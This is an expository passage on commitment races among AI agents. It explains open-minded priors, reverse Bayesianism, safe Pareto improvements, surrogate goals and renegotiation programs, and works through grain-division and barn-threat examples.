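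Different ideas of fairness make this more wasteful. By P's rule, Q deserves only 40 sacks. To make a demand for 60 unprofitable, P must accept it with a probability below 2/3. Q then gets slightly less than 40 sacks on average and P gets less than 27, because the grain goes to waste more than a third of the time. Both still do better than they would if conflict were certain.

Dai, who has thought about the problem since 2009, doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's response into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem he can't resolve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution should have.

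It is unclear how much greater intelligence would help agents coordinate. Soto compares beating a human at Go, which gets easier as a player improves, with beating a copy of oneself, which doesn't because the copy improves just as much. Smarter agents may find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to take a slightly larger share. Soto thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligent agents will easily avoid these problems.

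*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist influence by not simulating its opponent until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The paper's revised claim was that the method might still prevent a small overlap between two commitments from causing a disaster.

### Revising a commitment after thinking of something new

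An agent that has committed too early may be able to limit the damage by being open-minded, which means going back to revise its prior when it thinks of a new possibility. Macé and colleagues mention bargaining as a case where this matters, since an agent may never have considered its partner's attitude to fairness.

Suppose P had never imagined that anyone would divide the grain by need. It assumed that Q would wait, so it adopted a policy of demanding 60. Then Q also demands 60 and explains why. If P now thinks it should have given such a partner a probability of 50%, the expected value beforehand was only 30 for binding itself and 45 for waiting. P lowers its demand to 40, and both get something. If P thinks the probability should have been 10%, it keeps demanding 60 and both get nothing.

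The remedy therefore assumes that P has a sound way to assign probabilities to things it had never considered. One proposal, *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed. If P had assigned 80% and 20% to two kinds of partner, and now assigns 50% to a third, the first two fall to 40% and 10%. But this rule doesn't determine what probability the third kind should get. Macé and colleagues also cite philosophers who reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule, because discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

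Open-mindedness also assumes that P can still change course. The agent chooses only among policies that match what it has done so far. If P has already handed the negotiation to a machine that rejects anything below 60, adopting a better prior can no longer change P's demand.

An open-minded agent may also have reason to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest that a fixed policy may be easier for others to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. Agents could then race to commit to fixed policies. Soto thinks open-mindedness helps identify partial commitments that look good given what we now know, but doesn't remove the trade-off between responding and committing.

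### Making disagreement less costly

P and Q could instead leave their disagreement unresolved and make it less harmful. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they began with. Oesterheld and Conitzer formalised the idea in 2022 for people who bargain through delegates whose instructions they can change.

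In the notation that best fits the earlier examples, let p be the set of instructions the delegates would normally receive, and f(p) the changed set. The change f is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p under consideration and every party i,

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p),

where uᵢ is that party's utility. P and Q might tell their delegates to make the same demands as before, but to take 40 sacks each if both demand 60. They would still waste 20 sacks, but each would get 40 instead of nothing. If their demands are compatible, nothing changes. Neither has to accept the other's idea of fairness or reduce its own demand.

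The idea grew out of *surrogate goals*, which Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose Q threatens to burn down P's barn unless P hands over goods worth 40. Burning the barn would cost P 100 and Q 10. P now arranges for its delegate to treat the destruction of a worthless painting as if it were just as bad. Q can threaten the painting instead, which would cost Q only 1 to destroy. If P's delegate gives in 70% of the time to either threat, the expected results are:

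| Q threatens | P's expected result | Q's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The barn | −0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −58 | 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 25 |
| The painting | −0.7 × 40 = −28 | 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 1 = 27.7 |

Both do better if Q threatens the painting, although P is no less likely to give in.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* also describes renegotiation programs. Such a program follows its original bargaining strategy unless this leads to conflict with another renegotiation program. If it does, each program proposes an outcome that would be better for both, and they adopt it if their proposals match. In a 2024 paper, DiGiovanni and co-authors gave conditions under which every agent would want to use the same improvement, one that leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely to the others. In the grain example, each agent would get at least 40.

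Like mediators and program equilibria, these methods assume that agents can make credible commitments that others can check. They also require the parties to choose the same improvement. P and Q could both want to avoid conflict but propose different uses for the last 20 sacks.

DiGiovanni compares a further difficulty to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. If P and Q know they will get 40 each when their demands clash, binding oneself to 60 is worth 60(1 − c) + 40c, while waiting is still worth 50(1 − c) + 40c. Binding is now better whenever c is below 1, rather than only when c is below 1/5. The guarantee makes each clash less harmful but gives both agents more reason to risk one. They might also raise their demands. If each demands 90, giving in to the other is worth only 10.

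An agent that foresees this may refuse to take part unless its partner's demands stay the same. DiGiovanni considers one version of this condition in which an agent's demands must not depend on whether its partner takes part, and another in which they must not depend on what the agent believes about its partner taking part. It is an open question which of the two agents would insist on.

The definition also compares changed instructions only with the ones they replace. P might do better still by giving its delegate entirely different instructions, so the definition alone doesn't give P a reason to accept the change. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the justification for these methods.

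Finding a safe Pareto improvement can also take a lot of computation. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied, for three settings, how hard it is to decide whether such an improvement exists. They found efficient algorithms for some cases and proved that others are at least as hard as well-known problems that have no known fast general method.

Surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. If P adopts the surrogate goal first, it already cares about the painting when it chooses its demands, so Q's threats give it a reason not to inflate those demands. If P chooses its demands before it cares about the painting, Q may suspect that P raised them because it expected threats to be harmless. Agents that rush to commit themselves may therefore rule out arrangements that would have made their commitments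 less dangerous.
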